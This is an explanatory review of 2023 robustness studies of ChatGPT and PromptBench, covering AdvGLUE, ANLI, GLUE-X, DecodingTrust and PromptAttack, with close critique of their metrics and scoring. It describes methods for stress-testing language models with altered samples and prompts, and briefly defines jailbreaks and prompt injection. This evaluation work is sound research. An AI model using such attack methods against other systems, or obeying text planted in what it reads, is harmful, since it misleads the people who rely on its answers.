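# Westlake University and Microsoft Research Asia on language-model robustness: the ChatGPT study and PromptBench

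## Who did this work, and what kinds of robustness did it test?

Robustness is how well a model performs when its input is altered or unfamiliar. Most published scores for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, come from clean, carefully edited test questions. Users misspell words, phrase requests oddly and bring up subjects that no test covered, so a high score may not carry over to everyday use. In 2023 a group centred on Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, published two evaluations of robustness. The first, posted in February, tested ChatGPT on deliberately altered texts and on data meant to be unlike its training data. The second, posted in June as PromptBench, altered the instructions given to the models. Researchers from Westlake University in Hangzhou co-wrote both.

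### The people and the division of labour

Linyi Yang and Yue Zhang of Westlake's natural language processing (NLP) group co-wrote both studies with Jindong Wang and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia, and Microsoft led both.

According to the ChatGPT study's written statement of contributions, Jindong Wang led the project, designed the experiments, and wrote the code framework and the paper. Xixu Hu handled two of the datasets, and Wenxin Hou designed the instructions for the models. Hao Chen did the translation experiments and ran every ChatGPT test from the United States, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Runkai Zheng polished the text and organised the case study. None of these five was from Westlake, so it would be wrong to call this a Westlake study. The remaining authors, including Yang and Zhang, contributed by taking part from the first day and by reviewing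 and commenting on the paper.

PromptBench has a similar shape. Its paper now goes by the title it took in July 2024: Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, list eleven authors, with Yang seventh and Zhang tenth. Kaijie Zhu, the first author, came from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia; Jindong Wang was the corresponding author. The others included Hao Chen at Carnegie Mellon University, Yidong Wang and Wei Ye at Peking University, and Neil Zhenqiang Gong at Duke University. (A general software library took over the name PromptBench in December 2023, and it has no Westlake authors.)

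Westlake did lead a third, earlier project. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests how language models cope with data from unfamiliar sources. Linyi Yang shared first authorship with Shuibai Zhang, an intern at Westlake, and Yue Zhang was the corresponding author. Jindong Wang and Xing Xie were among the co-authors from outside Westlake. The same partners also wrote a literature survey, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023), again with Westlake first. So the Westlake group specialized in unfamiliar data, and the work on deliberately altered texts and instructions came mainly from Microsoft.

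### Prompts and samples

A language model's input usually has two parts. The prompt is the instruction that states the task, such as classifying a sentence as positive or negative and answering in one word. The sample is the data the task is applied to, in this case the sentence. Zhu and colleagues write this input as [P, x], where P is the prompt and x is the sample. It is called zero-shot because it contains no worked examples. A few-shot input, [P, E, x], includes solved examples (E) between the prompt and the sample. PromptBench uses three.

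The ChatGPT study altered samples and left the prompts unchanged, though it noted that prompts could be attacked too. PromptBench tested attacks on prompts. Zhu and colleagues thought prompts deserved their own benchmark because a damaged prompt may spoil the answer to every sample that follows it, while a damaged sample can spoil only one answer.

### Two kinds of robustness

Adversarial robustness is about the worst case. Suppose a film review calls a plot foolish, and someone types the word as "fo01ish". A human reader hardly notices, but a model may stop recognising the review as negative. To measure adversarial robustness one considers all the small changes of this sort that could be made to a sample and finds the one that hurts the model most. The formula in the ChatGPT study comes to this: the model's error under the most damaging small change, averaged over the test data. For a single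 sample, Zhu and colleagues write the search as

$$\max_{\delta \in C} L[f(x+\delta), y]$$

where x is the sample, y the right answer, f the model and δ the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and C is the set of changes that count as permissible. A lot depends on C. If it admitted any change at all, an attacker could turn "good" into "bad" and then blame the model for changing its mind.

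Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well a model performs on average when the data differs from what it learned from, even if nobody is looking for its weak spots. For example, a shop might take a model that learned to tell praise from complaint in film reviews and use it on reviews of phone cases. The second formula averages the model's error within each new distribution, then averages the results across distributions. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, uses the term in much the same sense, for natural shifts in real-world data.

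The OOD definition is hard to apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI has not disclosed what the model was trained on, so outside researchers cannot confirm that a dataset lies outside its training distribution. Yang and colleagues conceded for this reason that nobody had yet worked out how to define OOD generalization for such models. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested both kinds of robustness, using PromptBench for part of the adversarial testing, but still simply assumed that its OOD datasets were OOD for the models it tested.

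### Why this is not research on jailbreaks

The word "adversarial" has a different meaning in research on chatbot security, where it describes attempts to make a model do something it should not do. In a jailbreak, a user persuades a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, so that it leaks data or takes an action its user didn't want.

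The two Microsoft-led studies test whether a model still answers correctly when the task is legitimate and the right answer is harmless. Their scores don't measure how hard a model is to jailbreak, since a model could refuse every dangerous request and still misread a review because of a typo. Zhu and colleagues make this distinction themselves. Their altered prompts stand in for mistakes an ordinary user might make, and they admit to "a slight abuse of terminology" in calling such prompts adversarial.

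### GLUE, AdvGLUE and ANLI

Most of the test material derives from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which gathered nine English tasks from existing datasets so that researchers could compare models on all of them at once. Most are classification tasks, in which the model reads a sentence or a pair of sentences and picks a label. Five of the nine matter here because only they have an adversarial version. In the inference tasks, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or, in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

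| GLUE task | What the model decides | Items in the AdvGLUE test set | Outside data in GLUE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 1,420 | IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 422 | MRPC (news sentences), Twitter |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 1,864 | MNLI's mismatched section, SNLI, SICK |
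| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 968 | NewsQA |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first or not? | 304 | SciTail, HANS |

AdvGLUE, the adversarial version, comes from a separate team at the University of Illinois, Zhejiang University and Microsoft (Wang, Xu and colleagues, *Adversarial GLUE*, 2021). The team applied 14 attack methods to the five tasks. Some misspell words or swap in synonyms, while others rearrange the sentence or add a distraction, such as a random web link. The team also reused some examples that people had written by hand.

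The team used BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models of the time, as targets for the automatic methods. They kept an altered sample only if it fooled all the target models. Word-level alterations also had to leave at least 85 percent of the words unchanged. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining sample, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed and their answer matched the original label. These checks removed around 90 percent of the raw samples. Many had failed to fool the other target models or had changed too many words, and in others the alteration had changed the meaning or confused the human readers too. Without such filtering, models would lose marks for answers that were arguably right.

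The examples kept in AdvGLUE were hard for models. ELECTRA-large, a strong model in 2021, averaged 93.16 on ordinary GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa-large, the best model the team tested, reached 60.86 on AdvGLUE.

These scores only approximate the worst case in the definition, though, because the worst change for BERT need not be the worst for ChatGPT, and a fixed set of samples can't adapt to a new model. A good score on AdvGLUE may therefore only mean that old attacks have stopped working, although a poor score is still good evidence of weakness. Wang and colleagues published about a tenth of the data as a development set and kept the test set hidden, so anyone who wants a test score must upload the model, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with ChatGPT.

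To build ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and the University of North Carolina (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019) gave crowdworkers a short passage and a target label: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The worker had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would get wrong, with five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked each statement that fooled the model. The team then added the new examples to the training data, trained a stronger model, and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. This produced 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples, 1,200 of them from the third round.

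In one passage from that round, a goose runs onto a rugby field and leaves as the crowd chants its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model classified it as neither following from the passage nor contradicting it. The example involves no misspellings or substitutions. ANLI is adversarial because people wrote its examples to defeat a model, so it doesn't really fit the definition based on small changes to an input. A model that fails on it may have trouble with inference in general, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to typos.

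### GLUE-X, the Westlake-led test of unfamiliar data

GLUE-X trains models on GLUE's training data, then tests them, with no further training, on datasets from other sources that use the same labels. Yang and colleagues covered eight of the nine GLUE tasks with 15 outside datasets, most of which already existed. For the grammar task, in which a model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, they made a new dataset of 304,277 items from high-school English exams. They fine-tuned and tested 19 models this way, and separately tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with a few examples in the prompt. The published version is Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *GLUE-X*, in the Findings of the ACL, a main venue for NLP research.

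All 19 models did worse on the outside data, losing on average 20.05 percent of their GLUE score. ELECTRA-large did best, falling from 89.18 to 74.62, or about 16 percent. Annotators who saw a few GLUE examples and then labelled the outside data fell less, from 87.10 to 80.14, or about 8 percent. The human figure is slightly uncertain because the paper has two sets of human scores for three of the tasks, and the second set raises the average to 81.3. With either set, people scored between five and seven points higher than the best model on the outside data.

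Results varied widely by task. On grammar, ELECTRA-large dropped from 74.33 to 37.85, which accounts for nearly a third of its average loss. On sentiment, it fell only from 97.25 to 94.67, still above the human annotators' 92.36. The size of the drop seems to depend heavily on how far the out-of-distribution (OOD) data are from the training data, and GLUE-X does not hold that distance constant. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the shifts in GLUE-X as differences in where the data were collected, which can be large or small. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers tended to choose OOD test sets for their popularity and ended up with shifts too mild to be challenging. That objection seems to apply to the sentiment part of GLUE-X but not to the grammar part.

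Yang and colleagues also concluded that a model's architecture mattered more than its size. The T5 results support this conclusion, since the three versions lost between 17 and 19 percent even though the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. The ELECTRA results fit less well, since the large version lost 16 percent and the two smaller ones lost 20 and 21 percent.

The score for GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, fell from 78.39 to 66.90. The paper compares this drop of 11.49 points directly with the human loss of 7.82 percent, but as a percentage GPT-3.5 lost nearly 15. The paper also puts GPT-3.5 only slightly behind ELECTRA-large, at 69.68, but the eight task scores printed for ELECTRA-large in that comparison average 74.68, so the real gap was almost eight points. The comparison was also uneven because ELECTRA-large had trained on each task, while GPT-3.5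 had seen one example per label. Yuan and colleagues, using different OOD data, found that large models working from examples in the prompt did better than small fine-tuned ones. Yang and colleagues asked readers to treat their GPT figures with caution because they could not tell whether OpenAI's models had already trained on the test data.

GLUE-X and the ChatGPT study share one dataset, customer reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. The dataset dates from 2023, so it must have entered GLUE-X in a revision, within months of Jindong Wang's team testing ChatGPT on 331 of the same reviews. The reviews are used for sentiment analysis, the task on which ELECTRA-large's performance dropped least, although the ChatGPT study also kept a third label, neutral, which GLUE's version of the task lacks.

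## How robust was ChatGPT in February 2023?

In February 2023, ChatGPT handled altered text better than most language models of the time, but it still gave wrong answers on between 18 and 55 percent of the altered samples, depending on the task. These figures come from *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which concluded that ChatGPT had "consistent advantages" on most tasks but that its absolute performance was still "far from perfection". The results support the second conclusion, but they show an advantage on only some of the tasks. The study also includes no scores on unaltered text, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the alterations caused.

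### What the team tested

The team used the 13 February version of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not yet offer an API for it (an interface that lets programs send a model questions in bulk), so the team had to submit every sample through the chat service. All tests were zero-shot, with one fixed prompt per task. For QQP, the prompt asked whether two questions were equivalent and told the model to answer "equivalent" or "not_equivalent".

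The study compared ChatGPT with nine other models on the same tests. BART-L and DeBERTa-L have a little over 400 million parameters each. GPT-J, Flan-T5, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM are open models with 6 billion to 176 billion parameters. The last two, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, are OpenAI models based on GPT-3.

The adversarial samples came from AdvGLUE's public development set and from the third round of ANLI. One QQP pair reads "What are the best things in Hog Kong?" and "What is the best thing in Hong Kong?" The questions are labelled equivalent, but both ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 got this wrong. In a QNLI sample, a question about Genghis Khan's burial site begins with the meaningless handle "@uN66rN". Both models wrongly classified the accompanying sentence as not answering the question. Nobody checked whether they would have got it right without the handle.

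| Task | Samples | ChatGPT, % | Best of the other nine, % | Random guessing, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 39.9 | 40.5 (Flan-T5) | 50.0 |
| QQP | 78 | 18.0 | 28.2 (text-davinci-002) | 50.0 |
| MNLI | 121 | 32.2 | 44.6 (text-davinci-003) | 66.7 |
| QNLI | 148 | 34.5 | 38.5 (text-davinci-003) | 50.0 |
| RTE | 81 | 24.7 | 34.6 (text-davinci-003) | 50.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 55.3 | 57.7 (BART-L) | 66.7 |

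The paper calls these percentages attack success rates (ASR), and lower is better. ChatGPT has the lowest figure in every row, but some of the gaps are tiny. On SST-2 it made 59 errors and Flan-T5 made 60. On ANLI it led BART-L by 2.4 points, which could be chance even with 1,200 samples, and both models did only about ten points better than guessing. ChatGPT's lead is clearer on the other four tasks. Over the five AdvGLUE tasks together, it made 183 errors in 576 samples, while text-davinci-003, the closest rival, made 248, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

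It is less clear that this lead reflects greater robustness. Several of the other models could barely do the tasks. On QNLI, seven of the nine scored between 46 and 54 percent, which is about what guessing gives, so altering the text could hardly lower their scores. DeBERTa-large got 66.9 percent of the SST-2 samples wrong, which is worse than guessing. Yet the AdvGLUE team had found that the same model, once trained on the tasks, answered about 61 percent of their hidden test set correctly. Part of ChatGPT's advantage probably came from its ability to follow an instruction without any training examples, which is useful but different from robustness.

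### Reviews, diagnoses and translations

For the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, the team wanted text that ChatGPT could not have seen, so they picked two datasets released after its training data ended in 2021. From 205,053 Flipkart product reviews, they kept the 331 that were 150 to 160 characters long, to make the experiments easier. From DDXPlus, a set of about 1.3 million synthetic patients, they drew 100 records at random and translated them from French. Each record gave the patient's age and sex, the first symptom, and a dialogue of questions and answers. The model had to choose among 49 diseases or answer "cannot decide". The prompt required a one-word answer, although many of the listed diseases have names of two or three words.

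The team scored both tests with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On Flipkart, ChatGPT tied with DeBERTa-L at 60.6. On DDXPlus, it scored 20.2, against 19.6 for text-davinci-003 and 18.9 for text-davinci-002. With 100 patients, its lead is about one diagnosis. Wang, Hu and colleagues still described ChatGPT's understanding of dialogue as "astounding" and suggested that this skill explained its diagnostic score. That explanation is doubtful, because text-davinci-003 scored nearly as well without ChatGPT's training for conversation.

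The team itself doubted that the datasets were OOD. Product reviews and medical advice are common on the internet, so ChatGPT had probably been trained on plenty of similar text, even if it had never seen these particular examples. The Flipkart reviews may also be older than the dataset's publication date suggests.

The Flipkart labels also look unreliable. The paper prints five reviews as examples. One begins "worst product dont buy" and ends "good for nothing", but the dataset labels it positive, so ChatGPT's answer of negative was marked wrong. Another customer wrote that an item was "working fine" but came in a messy box. That review is labeled negative, and ChatGPT answered positive. Five examples are too few to show how common such labels are, but the labels may help explain why six of the ten models, despite very different sizes and designs, all scored between 57 and 61.

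The translation test was smaller still, with 30 sentences drawn at random from AdvGLUE. The team translated them into Chinese by hand and compared each model's translation with their own. On BLEU, a measure of how much wording two translations share, ChatGPT scored 26.27. It beat two small models built for translation (18.11 and 15.23) but trailed text-davinci-003 (30.60). On METEOR, a related measure, it fell slightly behind text-davinci-002 as well. So the claimed advantage in translation holds only against the two small translation models.

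### What the percentages measure

An attack success rate, by definition, counts only the samples that a model answers correctly before the alteration:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{samples answered correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it}}{\text{samples answered correctly before the alteration}}$$

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 original sentences wrong, and the alterations make it fail on 20 more. Its ASR is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent, while its error rate on the altered sentences is 40 percent.

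Judging from the tables, the published figures appear to be error rates, although the paper presents them as ASR and its appendix attempts the definition above. (As printed, the appendix formula divides by zero for every sample that the model gets wrong in its original form.) The clearest evidence is ANLI, whose writers composed each statement from scratch. The statements have no unaltered versions on which to check the model first, so an ASR cannot be calculated. The AdvGLUE figures also suggest error rates, because all five of ChatGPT's percentages correspond to a whole number of errors out of the full test set, such as 14 out of 78 for QQP. The random-guessing row fits an error rate too, but this is weak evidence because a model that guesses afresh each time would score the same under either measure.

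If ChatGPT would have missed a third of the original sentences anyway, its 34.5 percent error rate on QNLI is almost no evidence of how typos and stray handles affected it.

Other details of the reporting invite caution too:

- In the online results that Microsoft hosts with the code, GPT-J and BLOOM have identical scores in six of the eight classification columns. It may be a copying mistake. It is also possible that both models gave the same answer to every sample in a task. The figure 56.8 appears for five models on RTE, which fits the second explanation.
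- The online results include a model called T0 that the paper leaves out. T0 scored 36.5 percent on SST-2, better than ChatGPT's 39.9, so ChatGPT came first on all six tasks only because T0 was missing. T0 did much worse on the other five.
- The paper's Flan-T5 row carries the scores that the online page gives to T0 for Flipkart and DDXPlus.
- The text of the paper gives a total of 2,089 test samples, but the sizes in its table add up to 2,237. The difference is 148, the size of the SST-2 set and also of the QNLI set, so the total probably omits one of them.

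Rerunning the code would not settle these points. Microsoft warns that the models' outputs vary and need cleaning by hand, and recommends the code mainly for demonstration and practice.

Wang, Hu and colleagues called their study preliminary. They acknowledged that the datasets were small and mostly tested classification, that better prompts might raise the scores, and that the results did not show how well ChatGPT worked as a chat partner. They also wrote that they could have added data from before 2021 for comparison, and that the field still needed a way to judge how good a given score was. Adding scores on the original GLUE sentences would have been the simplest remedy, but they did not mention that these were missing.

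### Reception, and the missing baseline

Wang, Hu and colleagues presented the study at a workshop on trustworthy large-scale models at ICLR 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. The study was early; a month after it appeared, *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) still described robustness as a neglected side of research on these models. Larger tests soon followed, such as *Robustness of GPT Large Language Models on Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which applied 61 kinds of text alteration to 15 datasets with about 147,000 original samples. Later work on altered text still cites the ChatGPT study, for example *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

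*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, supplied the missing baseline within months. Boxin Wang and Bo Li, who had helped create AdvGLUE, also worked on this paper, which reported results on the full test set. The team tested the 1 March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is closely related to the ChatGPT that Jindong Wang's team had tested, on both the altered sentences and the originals. The table gives error rates in percent.

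| Task | ChatGPT, February 2023, altered | GPT-3.5, March 2023, original | GPT-3.5, March 2023, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 37.4 |
| QQP | 18.0 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
| MNLI | 32.2 | 31.9 | 42.3 |
| QNLI | 34.5 | 21.7 | 33.0 |
| RTE | 24.7 | 14.2 | 18.1 |

On SST-2, QQP and QNLI, the two sets of results for altered text agree within three points, which is reassuring about the first study's small samples. The middle column is more important. GPT-3.5's average accuracy fell 11.77 points, from 79.14 to 67.37 percent, so nearly two thirds of its error rate on altered text was already present on the originals. Most of the loss was on film reviews, where errors more than doubled, and there was very little on QQP. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* could not have distinguished these two cases. Later work still compares scores before and after alteration. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for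 instance, defines adversarial robustness as the drop in accuracy between the two.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also used a longer prompt to warn GPT-3.5 that an adversary might have added typos or swapped synonyms, and asked it to ignore these changes. Accuracy on altered text fell to 64.06 percent, and the share of answers outside the permitted labels rose from about 2 to 10 percent.

They also tested unfamiliar data differently, rewriting 872 film-review sentences in other styles instead of relying on existing datasets. GPT-3.5 scored 88.65 percent on the originals, about 81 percent on tweet-style versions, and 63 to 71 percent on biblical ones. Automatic rewriting can blur a sentence's meaning, but GPT-4 still got at least 83 percent of the biblical versions right, so most of them must have remained readable. In a second test, on news questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 73.45 percent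 for events of 2020 to 44.49 percent for events of early 2023. That drop mostly reflects missing knowledge. The news questions are also a clearer example of data from beyond the training period than product reviews, whose subjects hardly change from year to year.

### Attacks made for the model under test

AdvGLUE's attacks target BERT-type models, so Wang, Chen and colleagues also built AdvGLUE++, which targets three open chatbots whose design is closer to ChatGPT's. These are Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the AdvGLUE++ samples was between 49 and 60 percent, depending on which chatbot the attack targeted.

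Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, had the model attack itself. Their method, PromptAttack, gives the model a sentence with its correct label and asks for a new sentence with the same meaning that would receive a different label. Each prompt also sets one of nine rules for the change, such as altering at most two letters, replacing at most two words with synonyms, or adding a meaningless handle at the end. An automatic filter discards results that stray too far from the original. The attack succeeds if any of the nine attempts fools the model. This is closer to a worst-case test than AdvGLUE, because the search adapts to the model.

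Xu and colleagues calculated ASR properly, over the samples that GPT-3.5 had first answered correctly. AdvGLUE succeeded against it 25.51 percent of the time on average, and the strongest version of PromptAttack succeeded 48.34 percent of the time. On SST-2 the figures were 33.04 and 75.23 percent. One successful attack added ":)" to a sentence about the pleasure of finally leaving the cinema, and GPT-3.5 changed its answer from negative to positive. A smiley carries some sentiment, so this example is weaker evidence of poor robustness than other successful attacks, such as misspelling "bad" as "bsad".

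Their results weaken the case for AdvGLUE++, though. Its makers had not filtered the samples, so Xu and colleagues applied AdvGLUE's limit, restoring the original sentence wherever an attack had changed more than 15 percent of the words. The attacks then succeeded against GPT-3.5 only 6.64 percent of the time. Much of AdvGLUE++'s apparent power seems to come from heavy rewriting, which may change a sentence's meaning.

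They support the ChatGPT study on one point. GPT-3.5 resisted both AdvGLUE and PromptAttack better than the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model. OpenAI's 2023 models seem to have been more robust than the open alternatives, even if the first study measured the difference badly.

### Newer models

*Robustness in Large Language Models* listed AdvGLUE among the current benchmarks in 2025. The most direct comparison with 2023 comes from *aiXamine* (2025), a testing platform that uses 576 AdvGLUE samples, the same number as the ChatGPT study. The Chinese model DeepSeek Chat got about 142 of them wrong, compared with ChatGPT's 183. If the platform lists its scores in alphabetical order by task, as the sample counts suggest, errors fell from 20 to 7 on RTE, from 51 to 31 on QNLI and from 59 to 54 on SST-2, but rose from 14 to 19 on QQP. The two tests used different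 prompts, so small differences mean little.

Two years of progress thus brought a modest gain on these samples, possibly because some of the remaining errors are matters of opinion. For example, AdvGLUE labels "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor" as positive, but a sensible reader could disagree.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are harder to score on such tests. In *aiXamine*, versions of the Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored near zero on several AdvGLUE tasks. Guessing would have earned a third or a half of the marks, so the scoring software probably caused the low scores. It may have failed to find the answer at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

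Tests on harder material are more informative. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) tested models on altered multiple-choice science questions, some at graduate level. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini lost the least accuracy on average, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Llama 4 Scout did well on the original questions but much worse on the altered ones, so a good score on clean questions still does not guarantee robustness. Newer models have since replaced all three. On altered school mathematics problems, *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B lost 12.69 points and Llama-3.1-70B lost 11.45. GPT-3.5 lost about as much on AdvGLUE in 2023, although the tasks have little in common.

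More recent work suggests that reasoning makes models more robust but doesn't solve the problem. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put pressure on nine leading reasoning models over several turns of conversation, which is a different kind of test from altering a sample. Most held to their answers better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) placed irrelevant text before the question. Random text lowered the score of Qwen-VL, which handles images as well as text and writes out its reasoning, from 56 to 30 percent on one visual benchmark. Text optimised with access to the model's internals lowered it to about 18 percent. Ordinary users of a closed chatbot don't have that access, but they can paste in irrelevant text by accident.

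## What do PromptBench's scores measure, and how has it fared since?

PromptBench's scores measure how often a model gives the expected answer in the expected form. Zhu and colleagues attacked instructions with typos, replaced words, added text or rephrasing, and compared each model's scores before and after. On a classification task, a lower score after an attack can mean that the model chose the wrong label, or that it replied in words the scorer did not accept. Some scores are far below chance, which suggests that the scorer could not parse the replies. Later studies found that typos still somewhat reduce newer models' accuracy, but that ordinary rephrasing does less harm than PromptBench's results suggested.

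### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

On classification tasks, Zhu and colleagues counted a model's answer as correct only if it matched the label. One model replied "None of the above choices" to a prompt full of typos, which counts the same as picking the wrong label. The paper gives examples of both kinds of failure but doesn't say how often each occurred. An example scorer in the software library that later took over the PromptBench name shows how strict such matching can be. The scorer, given in the library's *Basic Usage*, converts "positive" to 1, "negative" to 0, and any other reply to −1, which matches no label. The 2023 experiments may have used less strict code.

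The scores on unaltered prompts suggest that this matters a lot. Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, averaged 21 percent on SST-2, which has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50. In a 2023 version of the paper, it also scored below chance on QNLI (28 percent), RTE (30 percent) and MMLU (15 percent), a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Dolly, another open model, scored 0.53 percent on QQP. A model that misunderstood a two-answer task and picked labels at random would still be right about half the time, so a score near zero means that it hardly ever produced a usable label. Zhu and colleagues took such results to mean that these models "struggle to genuinely understand the prompt", but a score near zero doesn't show how much a model understood.

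The team left Dolly out of the attacks because of its low scores but kept Vicuna. On SST-2, Vicuna's performance drop rate (PDR), the fraction of its original score that it lost, averaged 0.83. If Vicuna started from 21 percent, it would have ended below 4 percent. It probably started higher, because the team attacked only the best-performing prompts, but even a perfect score would have fallen to 17 percent, far below chance. So this PDR is weak evidence that the altered prompts made Vicuna worse at judging film reviews.

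GPT-4 shows the same pattern. In an extra experiment, the team combined altered prompts with AdvGLUE's altered samples. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Samples | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Original GLUE | 96.1 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 64.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| Unaltered | AdvGLUE | 63.5 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
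| Typos (DeepWordBug) | AdvGLUE | 66.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 64.3 |
| Random characters added (CheckList) | AdvGLUE | 69.6 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 56.1 | 72.8 | 64.6 |
| Words replaced (TextFooler) | AdvGLUE | 2.0 | 1.3 | 46.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Words replaced (BertAttack) | AdvGLUE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 71.6 | 24.6 |
| Rephrased through another language | AdvGLUE | 0.0 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 65.5 | 42.0 | 39.0 |

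Judging by the percentages, the team used AdvGLUE's public development set. If so, GPT-4 got 10 of the 455 two-way questions right with the TextFooler prompts, while random guessing would have got about 228 right. Swapping the two labels doesn't explain the result, because if GPT-4 had judged the sentences as well as before and then given the opposite label, it would have scored about 36 percent on SST-2 and 26 percent on RTE. Repeating one label doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4 would have been right whenever that label was correct. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 mostly replied with something other than a permitted label. This is inferred from the scores, which don't show what GPT-4 wrote. It could have been a correct answer in a full sentence, or a request to explain the garbled instruction.

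For some uses this makes no difference. If a shop's software sorts reviews by looking for a single word in the model's reply, any other reply breaks it, even if a person might find nothing wrong with that reply.

### Does better scoring remove the problem?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, directly tested the effect of scoring, although not with PromptBench's prompts. They used GPT-4o to write 12 versions of each instruction, varying the wording and answer format. They ran seven models on six benchmarks and scored most of the results in two ways. The first used the customary rules, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, or extract an answer from its text and match it against the correct one. In the second, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

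The model judge made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the usual rules, Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25 to 90 percent depending on the instruction, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.) The judge also made the ranking of the four open models steadier, and the average correlation between rankings under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the rules could recognise equivalent formulas, scores were stable without a judge.

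These results make it more plausible that scoring inflated PromptBench's performance drops, but they don't show by how much. The ARC-Challenge figures come from comparing probabilities, whereas PromptBench scored the models' written replies. Hua and colleagues also used ordinary paraphrases, not wording that an attack had selected because it hurt performance.

In their human check, the wording still mattered somewhat. People marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 instructions. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73 percent of the questions, while the instruction changed whether the model was right for the other 27 percent. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48 percent. Average accuracy can stay level despite these changes if the gains and losses cancel out.

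### How two weak models raised the average

The July 2024 version of the PromptBench paper puts the average loss under word-level attacks, which replace words in the instruction, at 39 percent in its introduction and 33 percent in its results section. The lower figure is about right, since the results table has 33 percent for TextFooler and 35 percent for BertAttack. An earlier version of the paper also has 33 percent in the introduction. Excluding prompts that human judges rejected as changing the meaning lowers the TextFooler and BertAttack losses only slightly, to 29 and 31 percent.

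Excluding Vicuna and Llama 2 changes the averages more. Without them, the two word-level attacks lower the remaining models' scores by an average of 21 and about 25 percent. These losses are still large, but they better represent models that could do the tasks before the attacks. Zhu and colleagues skipped some datasets for Vicuna and Llama 2 because the models' output on them was meaningless.

PDR divides by the original score, so the same loss counts for more in a weak model. A model that falls from 20 to 5 percent has a PDR of 0.75, while one that falls from 95 to 80 has a PDR of 0.16, although both lost 15 points. Dividing by a low score can also make small gains look enormous. Vicuna's average PDR was −1.39 on prompts that BertAttack had altered to harm T5, a small Google model. That figure would mean the altered prompts more than doubled Vicuna's score, but the standard deviation was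 5.67, so the average is almost meaningless.

### Prompts made for one model and used on another

PromptBench's typo and word-choice attacks search for the wording that most reduces a particular model's performance. The team tested GPT-4 with prompts made against ChatGPT rather than running a separate search for GPT-4.

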